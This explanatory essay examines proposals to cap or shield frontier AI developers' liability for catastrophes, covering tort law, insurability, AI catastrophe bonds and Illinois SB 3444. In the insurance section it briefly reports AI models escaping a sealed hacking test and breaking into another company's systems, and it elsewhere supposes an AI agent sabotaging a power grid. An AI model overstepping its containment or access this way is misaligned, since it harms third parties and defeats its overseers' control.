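# Proposals to Limit AI Developers' Liability for Catastrophe, and What They Concede

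## The question and the law behind it

Companies, legislators and legal scholars have proposed limiting the liability of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, when one of their systems causes a catastrophe. Some proposals would cap what the developer must pay. Others would protect developers that meet stated safety conditions, or would commit public money to losses that neither the developer nor its insurers could cover. Some legal scholars instead want developers to pay in more cases or to pay larger sums.

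What does a company admit when it says its product might cause a catastrophe and also seeks to limit what it would owe? The question became public in September 2026, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would not act as a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

In the United States, the answer starts with tort law, under which people sue those who have wronged them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls tort liability the country's "current default governance mechanism" for frontier AI development. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, argue that existing liability law would do more for safety than new rules. But courts have set few precedents on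 who pays when an AI agent causes harm or how careful a developer has to be.

### What tort law is for

Tort law applies even between people who have no contract with each other. This matters for AI because many victims of a catastrophe would be third parties who had not built, sold or used the system.

The most obvious purpose of a tort suit is compensation. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines compensatory damages as those that aim to return the plaintiff to his or her position before the injury. Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., the American judge whose book *The Common Law* (1881) shaped much later theory, doubted that compensation could be the point of the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* explains his argument that tort suits take a great deal of time and money, and that they deliver compensation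 only when the injurer is both a wrongdoer and able to pay.

Holmes put more weight on responsibility and deterrence. People who expect to pay for the damage they cause have a reason to avoid causing it, and legal economists later built a theory on this. In their view, a good liability rule leads people to spend on safety until a further precaution would cost more than it saves.

Other theorists, including the legal philosopher Ernest Weinrib, object that incentives cannot explain why a particular injurer owes money to a particular victim, since a fine could deter and a public fund could compensate just as well. Weinrib instead explains liability as corrective justice, an idea he takes from Aristotle. In his view, the injury is a wrong between two parties, and the injurer repairs it by paying the person wronged.

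### Negligence, strict liability and the ability to pay

Suppose a frontier developer can pay at most $100 billion, counting everything it owns and all its insurance. Its model might cause a loss of $500 million by corrupting a hospital group's records, $50 billion by cutting off power to a large region for weeks, or $2 trillion by helping someone release an engineered virus. The hospital loss would cost half a percent of what the developer can pay, and the blackout would cost half. The developer could cover only 5% of the loss from the epidemic.

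Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The Ninth Circuit's *FELA—Negligence Defined*, a jury instruction for railroad injury cases, measures reasonable care by what "reasonably prudent persons" would do in similar circumstances. The developer would be negligent if it let an AI agent operate power-grid software without the tests that a prudent company would have run, and the agent then caused the blackout. It would owe this care even to people who had never heard of it. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and security, explains that the duty extends to everyone a company foreseeably puts at risk and covers how a developer builds, stores and releases its systems. Negligence is the only form of liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law, according to Ramakrishnan's 2026 law review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of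 Artificial Intelligence*.

Under strict liability, a person who causes harm is liable for it even if they took reasonable care. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a person whose dynamite blasting throws rubble onto a neighbor and a person whose pet tiger bites off a neighbor's hand. Both must pay however careful they were, because the law classes such activities as abnormally dangerous. If courts treated frontier AI the same way, the developer would owe $50 billion for the blackout even if it had run every test a prudent company would run.

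A strict rule also spares victims from having to prove fault. That could matter a good deal here. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that AI's complexity can make the facts too unclear for a plaintiff to prove carelessness. American courts faced a similar difficulty with manufactured goods in the mid-twentieth century and responded with strict liability for defective products, although they have since moved back toward negligence for defects of design and warning. It is still unsettled whether an AI model is a product under this law, and Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly resolved the question for software.

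Strict liability and negligence can lead a developer to take the same care but make different people bear the loss. Suppose a $400 million test would cut the chance of the blackout from 3 percent to 1 percent. The expected saving is 2 percent of $50 billion, or $1 billion, so the test is worth its cost. The developer would run it under strict liability to lower its own expected bill, and under negligence because a court could call the omission careless. Now suppose the test costs $3 billion. On the economic reading of negligence, which the judge and scholar Richard Posner introduced, skipping a precaution that costs more than it saves is not careless. The developer would skip the test under either rule. If the blackout then happened, the victims would bear the $50 billion loss under negligence, and the developer would pay it under strict liability. Juries do not make these calculations, however,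 and might well find the omission unreasonable anyway.

Punitive damages are payments beyond the victim's loss that a court awards to punish or deter. The *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law that Ramakrishnan quotes, allows them for outrageous conduct, including conduct that shows "reckless indifference to the rights of others." If a developer's own tests had shown that its model would guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and its executives had released the model anyway, a court could add punitive damages to the compensation. Ramakrishnan expects that a developer would invite such an award if it defended releasing a dangerous model by arguing that it had been unable to reduce the risk. Punitive damages are very rare outside the United States, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

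None of these rules works as intended on a defendant that cannot pay. Lawyers and economists call such a defendant judgment-proof, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) observes that the problem arises for firms as well as individuals. In the epidemic, the example developer would pay $100 billion of the $2 trillion, or five cents on the dollar. The shortfall also weakens its incentive to prevent the accident. Suppose a $5 billion safety program would cut the chance of the epidemic from 3 percent to 1 percent. The program would lower the expected loss by $40 billion. But because the developer can never lose more than $100 billion, its own expected bill would fall by only $2 billion, and it would turn the program down if it considered only its own money.

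Weil wrote in the magazine Noema that once a harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much larger it gets. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer has no incentive to choose the safer release, because either accident would bankrupt it. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule leaves it some incentive, since a developer that took more care might persuade a jury that it owed nothing.

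### Insurance and reinsurance

Liability insurance replaces a small chance of a very large payment with a certain, much smaller one. Suppose that 1,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance per year of owing $500 million, and that accidents at different firms are independent. An insurer can expect about ten accidents and $5 billion in claims a year, so it must charge each firm $5 million, plus something for its costs and profit. Most years would bring between four and sixteen accidents, so the insurer also needs reserves for the bad ones. Requiring firms to carry insurance tends to make them more careful when insurers can observe what they do, and less careful when insurers cannot, according to *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005).

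Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy against very large losses. An insurer might cover the first $100 million of each claim and pay a reinsurer to cover the next $400 million. The reinsurer sells similar contracts to insurers in many countries against largely unrelated perils, such as storms and shipwrecks, so premiums from lines of business with few claims help pay for a disaster in another. Insurers can also pool their capacity and cover a risk jointly, as they do for American nuclear plants. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, judges that they would almost certainly have to do this for catastrophic AI risks. Reinsurance and pooling spread a loss over more capital but do not reduce it, and they work best when large claims do not arrive together. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing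 policies to cover most or all of the AI perils seen so far, but it treats catastrophic risks separately.

### Three kinds of limit

A liability cap is a legal maximum on what a defendant must pay for one event. It changes how much the developer owes.

A safe harbor protects a defendant who meets stated conditions from some or all liability, so it changes whether the developer owes anything. For example, a legislature might protect a developer that had published a safety plan and followed it. Illinois Senate Bill 3444 is a proposal of this kind.

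Under a state backstop, the government promises to pay losses above what developers and private insurers cover. Governments already make similar promises for other risks, and Trout cites public reinsurance for terrorism and public indemnity for nuclear accidents.

The cases below show who would pay for a loss caused by the example developer, with a cap of $10 billion, a safe harbor that removes all liability, and a backstop that begins at $100 billion. Each case assumes that a court would hold the developer liable for the whole loss if no limit applied.

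| Rule | $500 million loss | $50 billion loss | $2 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Developer pays all | Developer pays all | Developer pays $100 billion; victims bear $1.9 trillion |
| Cap | Developer pays all | Developer pays $10 billion; victims bear $40 billion | Developer pays $10 billion; victims bear $1.99 trillion |
| Safe harbor, conditions met | Victims bear all | Victims bear all | Victims bear all |
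| State backstop | Developer pays all | Developer pays all | Developer pays $100 billion; taxpayers pay $1.9 trillion |

Some victims would have their own insurance, so their insurers would bear part of their share. Even so, the rules differ considerably on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law* presents as the underlying question, which is whether victims, the whole community, those responsible or someone else should bear the costs of misfortune. With the backstop, the epidemic's victims receive full compensation and the developer pays exactly what it would have paid with no limit, so its already weak incentive to be careful gets no weaker. A believer in corrective justice would still object that taxpayers had paid for a wrong they did not commit.

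A cap can also reduce victims' compensation less than it appears to. Trout points out that solvency limits what any defendant pays, whatever the law provides. A cap of $200 billion would not reduce what this developer's victims receive, because the developer runs out of money at $100 billion. Trout would set the cap well above what developers could pay and require them to carry insurance, which would increase the money available to victims. The proposal also makes liability exclusive, meaning that the developer is liable and its suppliers and customers are not. Liability would be strict as well, so a company that accepted a cap on these terms would give up the defense that it had taken reasonable care.

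### The charge of admission

A critic can argue that by asking for a limit on its liability, a developer admits that building artificial general intelligence (AGI) imposes on the public a risk that no one will insure. AGI here means AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The argument has five premises.

1. **Developers ask for limits on their liability.** Public statements, lobbying and support for particular bills can show which companies have asked, and for which kind of limit.
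2. **They ask because they expect losses that they could not bear.** This is a claim about motive. It requires that the companies have something like the $2 trillion epidemic in mind, and not just the cost of ordinary lawsuits.
3. **Such losses are uninsurable.** Private insurers will not, or cannot, sell cover that would pay them.
4. **The public therefore carries the risk, and does not impose a like risk in return.** When neither the developer nor an insurer can pay, the loss stays with the victims or passes to taxpayers. Their own activities do not expose the developer to anything comparable, which makes the risk nonreciprocal.
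5. **Imposing a risk in this way is wrong without consent or compensation.** The people at risk would have to agree to it, or someone would have to make good their losses.

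## What makes a risk uninsurable, and whether frontier AI qualifies

The charge that proposals to limit liability amount to an admission rests partly on the claim that no private insurer would cover the kind of catastrophe a frontier developer fears. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, gave this claim some support in October 2026 with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies must file before they first sell shares to the public. Anthropic warned investors in the filing that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, as Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). A single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses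 Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

An insurer may lack the expertise to price a risk or the capacity to pay the claim. It may learn to price the risk, but that would not give it the money to pay.

### The conditions of insurability

Insurers usually judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982). Losses should occur at random, and often enough for an insurer to estimate their frequency. The insurer should be able to afford both the average loss and the largest possible loss, and should know nearly as much about the risk as its customer does. The premium has to cover claims and still be low enough that customers will pay it, and both sides have to accept the limits on cover. The law and public policy also have to allow the insurance.

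The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, applied these criteria to generative AI in October 2025. It found the worst problems in the maximum possible loss, the average loss and the information gap between insurers and customers, though it described such judgments as inherently subjective. It focused mostly on businesses that use AI, whose claims might come from a wrong diagnosis or an infringed copyright. A developer whose model could cause a regional blackout is harder to insure by nearly all of these criteria.

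Insurers cannot use past claims to estimate the probability of the $50 billion blackout, because no AI system has caused one. If the blackout has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, an insurer covering all of it should expect to pay an average of $50 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 50, the average is $1 billion. Even ordinary claims vary widely, from the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's false answer cost Air Canada to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank. Developers also restrict access to some of their most capable models. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that this leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk."

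In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout considers the complaint about missing data overrated. Trout points out that every new risk lacks a loss history, and that testers can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails, which nobody could do with a nuclear plant. Even so, by the 1970s nuclear insurers were estimating one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report of the time put it at one in every 20,000 years. (Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, which sells AI insurance, but finished the research before joining.) Testing can show whether a model would help a novice make a virus, but not how many novices will try. Trout also accepts that AI changes so fast that past losses may be a poor guide to future ones.

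An insurer can limit its maximum loss by writing a cap into the policy. If it sells $50 million of cover against an epidemic, it owes no more than $50 million even if the epidemic costs $2 trillion. A huge potential loss therefore does not stop insurers from selling some cover, although it may stop them from selling enough. A legal cap on liability makes a risk easier to insure in much the same way, by reducing the potential claim but not the harm.

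Policy limits help less when one event produces claims under thousands of policies. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford an AI provider's mistake that turned into 1,000 or 10,000 losses, "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk." The 1,000 firms in the earlier example had independent accidents, and their claims would average $5 billion a year and reach perhaps $8 billion in a bad year. Suppose instead that all the firms run the same AI model, and that a single defect, with a 1 percent chance of appearing each year, would make them all fail together. Claims would still average $5 billion a year, but each year would have a 99 percent chance of no claims and a 1 percent chance of $500 billion in claims. The insurer would collect the same basic premium but need about sixty times the reserves.

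Insuring the developers instead of their customers does not solve this, because there are too few developers. The pooled premiums of about five companies could not cover one member's $2 trillion loss.

Insurers also worry about how customers behave once insured and about adverse selection, the tendency of the riskiest customers to be the keenest to buy. The Geneva Association saw signs of adverse selection in a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, where firms that had already suffered severe AI failures showed more demand for cover. Trout suspects something similar among developers, since the company most willing to race ahead probably underestimates the danger most. An insurer that relied on that company's own account of its risks could badly undercharge it.

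Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else will pay. Frontier AI is unusual because a developer that can pay at most $100 billion already has little financial reason to worry about losses above that. Trout argues that an insurer with its own money at stake could inspect such a developer's work and insist on safeguards, making it more careful than it would be uninsured. The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff are skeptical because they found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced their security requirements weakly. Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently begun to scan customers' systems continuously and to demand particular protections. But scanning a company's network is much simpler than inspecting a frontier model, and the Lloyd's Market Association reported in 2025 that insurers often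 could not tell whether a customer was using AI at all.

The last test is whether anyone could afford the premium. If each disaster had a 1 percent chance of happening in a given year, the expected annual loss would be $500 million for the blackout and $20 billion for the epidemic. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. Insurers charge well above the expected loss when a risk is this uncertain, so cover for the blackout would be expensive but conceivable, while full cover for the epidemic could easily cost more than the company took in.

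### Three meanings of "uninsurable"

People call a risk "uninsurable" in at least three situations. In the first, insurers could bear the loss but will not quote a price because they do not know how likely it is. Experience can solve this pricing problem. In the second, the loss exceeds the capital of insurers and their investors. In the third, insurance is impossible in principle because no insurer, court or claimant would be left after the event.

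The obstacle to insuring the $500 million hospital loss is pricing. Insurers routinely cover much larger sums when they understand the risk, and a single big company can buy several billion dollars of property insurance, according to CSIS. Insurers have the capital but have been reluctant to commit it to AI developers.

The $50 billion blackout is harder to classify. Aon put the capital of the world's reinsurers at about $715 billion at the end of 2024, including roughly $50 billion from catastrophe bonds. The blackout would consume about 7 percent of that capital, which would hurt the reinsurers but not ruin them. American property and casualty insurers held about another $1.1 trillion. The industry survived the attacks of September 11, 2001, which cost insurers $32.5 billion, but Trout notes that insurers then quickly limited their terrorism cover or left the market. Insurers could pay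 for the blackout if they had spread the risk widely enough beforehand. But they are unlikely to offer one customer that much cover, even with good data, so better pricing would solve only part of the problem.

The $2 trillion epidemic would cost nearly three times the reinsurers' capital, and more than the capital of reinsurers and American insurers combined. Those funds also have to cover storms, fires and car crashes, and the epidemic would bring a wave of life and health insurance claims at the same time. The $2 trillion figure is reasonable for a pandemic, given that Trout cites an estimate that the coronavirus cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. Insurers could cover part of such a loss, but most of it would fall on someone else.

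Human extinction belongs in the last category. Anthropic told investors in its filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," as Nolan reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Liability insurance pays what a defendant owes to the people it has harmed. After an extinction, there would be no one to bring a claim, no court to hear it and no insurer to pay it. Even perfect data and unlimited capital would not change this. The same would be largely true after a collapse that left some survivors but no working courts or banks.

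A developer's expected legal bill for human extinction is zero under either negligence or strict liability, with or without a cap, because no one would be left to sue. A company that feared only extinction would therefore gain nothing from a limit on its liability. If a developer admits to a risk by asking for a limit, that risk must be of a smaller disaster, with survivors who could sue. Ordinary damages also cannot deter extinction, so some scholars would use punitive damages to make developers pay for losses for which no one could collect compensation.

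### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Insurers spent these two years removing AI from ordinary business policies. They do it with endorsements, which are clauses that amend a standard policy, and they file the wording with state insurance commissioners. W.R. Berkley filed one of the broadest, which excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that incorporate the technology. CSIS points out that this wording lets the insurer refuse a claim if the plaintiff merely alleges that AI played a part.

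The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy language for much of the American market, introduced a generative AI exclusion for commercial general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages property. The exclusion took effect on January 1, 2026. It is a milder threat to coverage because ISO's members can choose whether to adopt it. More than 60 insurers, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG, filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and by April state commissioners had approved over 80 percent of such requests. A filing does not always lead to an exclusion, and AIG said it had no current plans to use its own.

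Other insurers have used their exclusions. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (2026), Rosanes reported in August that 2,369 generative AI exclusion records were in force. No admitted product (one from a state-licensed insurer) was available to replace the lost cover. Rosanes wrote in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026) that ISO's exclusion was on thousands of general liability policies by September.

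How much cover remains depends on the harm. A chart in the Geneva Association's report, adapted from Aon's work, compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of business insurance, and by CSIS's count 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded. But insurers still cover some harms, including bodily injury and physical property damage, which are the main harms in a blackout or an epidemic. Much of the remaining cover is "silent," meaning the policy does not mention AI and the insurer never charged for it. In a July 2026 report with co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, AIUC estimated that silent cover accounts for over 90% of what insurers could owe because of AI agents. Insurers may withdraw this cover quickly once they notice it.

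An accident that same month showed how unclear the position is. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped from a sealed test of their hacking ability and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so it was clearly a third party. It asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power for community defenses, and OpenAI has not agreed. Security officers who reviewed the incident advised companies to check how their cyber policies define a "user," because a policy that covers only the acts of employees and contractors might not cover those of a rogue AI agent. ISO was already drafting an exclusion for agents when the news broke.

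Some people in the industry think insurers' retreat from AI has gone too far. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026). Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI, said insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it (Hinton, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, 2026). Brokers make money when cover is available, and Kenneally's company would profit if insurers started pricing AI, but the filings support the general trend that she and Doyle describe.

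All this mostly concerns businesses that use AI, but the developers' own insurance is thin as well. The Financial Times reported in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* (October 2025) that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although another source put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would pay for three fifths of the hospital loss and 0.6 percent of the blackout loss. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026).

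OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money to cover claims, and has discussed forming a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers its own parent. Apart from any reinsurance it buys, a captive pays claims with its parent's money, which may be considerable. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares. That is more than the example developer could pay in total, but Anthropic had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. For now, a victim of a large AI accident would depend far more on the money the developer had left than on its insurers.

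Specialist firms sell AI cover, but in small amounts. Armilla, which sells policies backed by syndicates at Lloyd's of London, insures against faulty AI output and regulatory violations for up to $25 million per customer. AIUC offers up to $50 million. A developer would need ten $50 million policies to cover the hospital loss and a thousand to cover the blackout, and insurers might not sell that many. Many specialist products are also not designed for catastrophes. Munich Re's aiSure, on the market since 2018, pays when an AI system falls short of an agreed accuracy or error rate. A policy from the start-up Testudo covers lawsuits against companies that use generative AI.

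These sellers benefit from persuading customers that AI is dangerous enough to need insurance and that its risks are predictable enough to price. Testudo, for instance, compiled the widely quoted figure that American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. The sellers' low coverage limits are better evidence than their marketing, because the limits show how much money their backers are willing to lose.

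### Catastrophe bonds for AI

A catastrophe bond covers disaster losses with money from investors instead of insurance companies. The investors earn a high rate of interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Reinsurers use these bonds mainly for hurricanes and earthquakes. In January 2026 Reti and Weil proposed them for frontier AI in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers.

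The developer would set up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, to issue the bond. Hedge funds and other large investors would buy it, and the vehicle would hold their money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors interest every year, much as it would pay an insurance premium. If no catastrophe occurred before the bond expired, the investors would get their money back. If one did, the vehicle would release some or all of the money to pay for the harm, and the investors would bear that loss. Because the money would be set aside in advance, it would be available even if the developer were bankrupt by then.

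The difficult part is defining what counts as a catastrophe. Payment could wait until a court awarded damages, which would be accurate but slow. It could instead follow a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources on its own, but someone would have to decide in advance which events indicate a catastrophe. Payment could also follow once AI losses across the industry passed a threshold. Because this wouldn't depend on which company was to blame, it would avoid arguments over fault but weaken each company's incentive to be careful. Reti and Weil suggest a mixture in which a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court's finding of liability releases it.

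Reti and Weil would also tie each developer's interest rate to an independent index of its safety practices, so that safer companies paid less. To estimate the rate, they assume investors would lose 2 percent of their money in an average year. Investors would want that back, plus a reward for the risk, which they put at four to six times the expected loss because AI is so poorly understood. The rate would then be 2 percent plus 8 to 12 percent, or 10 to 14 percent a year. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the $50 million would support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

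The bonds' price might be as useful as the money they raise. Developers, politicians and researchers disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and investors would stake money on their own estimates. Reti and Weil argue that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible rates, it would be a sign that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed.

A failed sale would be an ambiguous sign. Investors might also stay away because they did not understand the trigger, or because an AI disaster would make their technology shares fall in the same week. Reti and Weil acknowledge the second problem and suggest that investors could bet against technology stocks to offset it. Even a successful sale would leave the probability unclear. Under their formula, a rate of 12 percent could reflect an expected loss of 2 percent plus a reward of five times that loss, or an expected loss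 of 4 percent plus a reward of twice that loss. Nobody could tell from the rate alone whether investors thought the danger was large or just strongly disliked it.

The comparison with hurricanes is also imperfect because no insurer can cause a hurricane, whereas a developer's decisions affect whether its AI causes a disaster. Investors would therefore have to rely heavily on the safety index. Reti and Weil suggest that the index could build on the work of existing evaluation groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, but nobody has yet shown that such an index would predict catastrophes.

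Bonds worth $500 million could pay for the hospital loss in full, but would cover only 1 percent of the blackout loss and 0.025 percent of the epidemic loss. Even at $5 billion, the most optimistic figure, they would cover only 10 percent of the blackout loss.

Investors would not demand extra interest for the risk of extinction, because someone who owned the bond when humanity died out would be no worse off than someone who had kept the cash. Reti and Weil nonetheless expect the bonds to make extinction less likely, because the precautions that lowered a developer's rate would also guard against worse disasters. This is plausible for some precautions, such as secure testing, but a precaution that prevented only extinction would not lower the rate.

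### Uninsurable, or only new?

Insurers have retreated from new risks before and come back. They excluded computer-related losses from general policies in the 2000s and 2010s while specialists built a separate cyber market, which now brings in billions of dollars a year. Lawyers who advise insurers think the AI exclusions are the start of the same sequence. If they are right, the filings of 2025 and 2026 mainly show that insurers do not want to cover AI unintentionally, at premiums they set before AI risk mattered.

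Part of the uncertainty is legal, because an insurer has to predict what a court will order as well as what an AI system will do. Legislatures could reduce that part. Trout argues that liability without proof of fault would let insurers concentrate on the technology instead of guessing whether a court will find negligence. Independent inspections and better records of AI incidents would also help. The case that the hospital loss is "only new" is therefore strong.

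CSIS is more concerned about delay, because cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and a similar wait would leave AI largely uninsured while businesses are adopting it. It also stresses that experience will not make correlated losses independent. As long as thousands of companies depend on a few models, one defect can affect them all, and even an insurer with perfect records would need enough capital to pay all their claims at once. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for such losses.

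Trout would have the developers pool their money first. They could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear operators did for some of their risks. Each member would then have a reason to watch the others, since it would help pay for their accidents. Five members the size of the example developer could cover the $50 billion blackout without an outside insurer by paying $10 billion each. If they spent all their money on the epidemic, they would raise $500 billion and all go bankrupt. The other $1.5 trillion would still fall on victims or taxpayers, and experience with smaller claims would not change that.

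## Safe harbors and conditional immunity

A safe harbor leaves losses with the victims if the developer has met certain conditions. The public may still benefit if those conditions make a disaster less likely, so the merit of a safe harbor depends on what it requires of developers. Bills in Illinois and Congress would have protected developers that published safety documents, while a California bill would have protected those with private certification.

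### What Illinois SB 3444 would have protected

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026. The bill covered developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 computational operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026), an article in the marketing trade publication PPC Land, reports that Wired expected this to include OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta.

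The bill protected these companies only from liability for "critical harms." A critical harm had to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or do at least $1 billion of damage to property rights. It counted only if the model had helped to create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or had acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

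The size requirement applied to such weapons too. If a chemical attack had injured 40 people and damaged little property, the developer would have had no special protection against the victims' lawsuits. Some press accounts got this wrong. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) listed the development of such a weapon as a critical harm in itself, alongside mass casualties and property damage.

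To qualify for the shield, a developer had to publish a safety and security protocol. The protocol would summarize how the developer tested for critical harms, which results it would treat as dangerous, what it might do about them, and how it would monitor a model after release. The developer also had to publish a transparency report with each new model, summarizing the test results and any steps it had taken to address the risks. It could redact both documents to protect security or trade secrets.

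These conditions were easy to meet. The developer wrote its own protocol, no outsider had to check it, and the bill set no minimum level of safety. The developer had to follow the protocol only "prior to the release of the frontier model," so it could have ignored its monitoring plan afterward and kept the shield. It could skip both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks from a model it had already evaluated.

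A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose AI, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models, even if they did poorly. Complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework was also enough. California and New York had already passed laws requiring the largest developers to adopt and follow safety frameworks, so a company might have qualified for the Illinois liability shield without doing anything new.

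A developer would have lost the shield if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness generally means disregarding a known, serious risk, while negligence includes overlooking a risk that a reasonable company would have noticed. The bill therefore excused ordinary carelessness but not the kind of conduct that can lead to punitive damages. A developer would probably have lost the shield if it had released a model that its own tests showed would guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. If it had never run the tests, it might have kept the shield, because its victims would have needed other evidence that it knew of the danger.

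The bill protected only developers. Victims of a blackout could still have sued a power company that carelessly put an AI agent in charge of its grid, although the company might have had much less money than the developer. The bill also could not have changed the law of other states, so many victims of a national disaster could have sued under their own state's law.

### The example losses under SB 3444

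The table applies the bill to the three example losses, with three versions of the blackout. The assumptions are that the example developer published the required documents, that it was negligent but not reckless, that Illinois law governs every claim, and that the developer would owe the whole loss if there were no shield.

| Event | Critical harm? | What the developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent corrupts a hospital group's records ($500 million) | No | $500 million |
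| An AI agent causes a blackout through an innocent error ($50 billion) | No | $50 billion |
| An AI agent sabotages the grid without human direction ($50 billion) | Yes | Nothing |
| A hacker directs an AI system to attack the grid ($50 billion) | Probably not | $50 billion |
| An AI system helps someone release an engineered virus ($2 trillion) | Yes | Nothing, instead of $100 billion |

The hospital loss is below the $1 billion threshold, so ordinary liability would remain based on the financial loss alone. But the shield would also apply to the hospital case if the corrupted records led to the death or serious injury of 100 patients and a person who corrupted them in the same way would have committed a crime.

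The $50 billion blackout is large enough to meet the shield's threshold. Much of that sum would be lost business, which a court might not treat as damage to property rights, but a regional blackout lasting weeks would almost certainly kill or seriously injure more than 100 people. Whether the developer had to pay would depend on how the AI system caused the blackout. If an AI agent cut off the power by mistake, the shield would usually not apply, because a human operator who made the same honest mistake would usually have committed no crime. The shield would apply if the agent cut off the power deliberately, because sabotage is a crime. The developer would therefore have to pay for an accident but not for sabotage, which most people would consider a worse failure of its product.

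Liability would also drop abruptly at the threshold. A negligent developer would owe $999 million for a loss of that size, but nothing for a loss of $1 billion. Suppose an AI agent's attack on a computer network is on course to do $1.2 billion of damage, and the developer could limit it to $900 million by shutting down its service. Doing so would raise the developer's liability from nothing to $900 million. A company that deliberately let the damage grow would lose its immunity, but one that was merely slow to respond might keep it.

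The bill also did not clearly require the casualties to come from a single event. A developer might have argued that 100 separate deaths over several years added up to one critical harm. If a court had agreed, families who could each have sued over a single death would have lost their claims because the deaths were counted together.

### What could justify protecting the largest harms?

The bill included no findings explaining why protection should start where the harm becomes catastrophic. One possible reason is that liability has little effect on a company once the loss far exceeds what it can pay. The $2 trillion epidemic fits that reasoning, but the bill's threshold was only 1 percent of what the example developer can pay. Liability for the blackout would take half of what the developer has, which gives it a strong financial reason to be careful that the shield would remove. Even in the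 epidemic, the shield would deprive victims of the $100 billion they could otherwise collect.

Another possible reason for the shield is that someone else may be more to blame. A person who releases a virus is guiltier than the company whose model they used. But courts can already take this into account in a negligence case by asking whether the developer should have foreseen the crime and guarded against it. This reason also doesn't explain why developers should be shielded when an AI agent acts on its own, since there is then no human criminal to blame.

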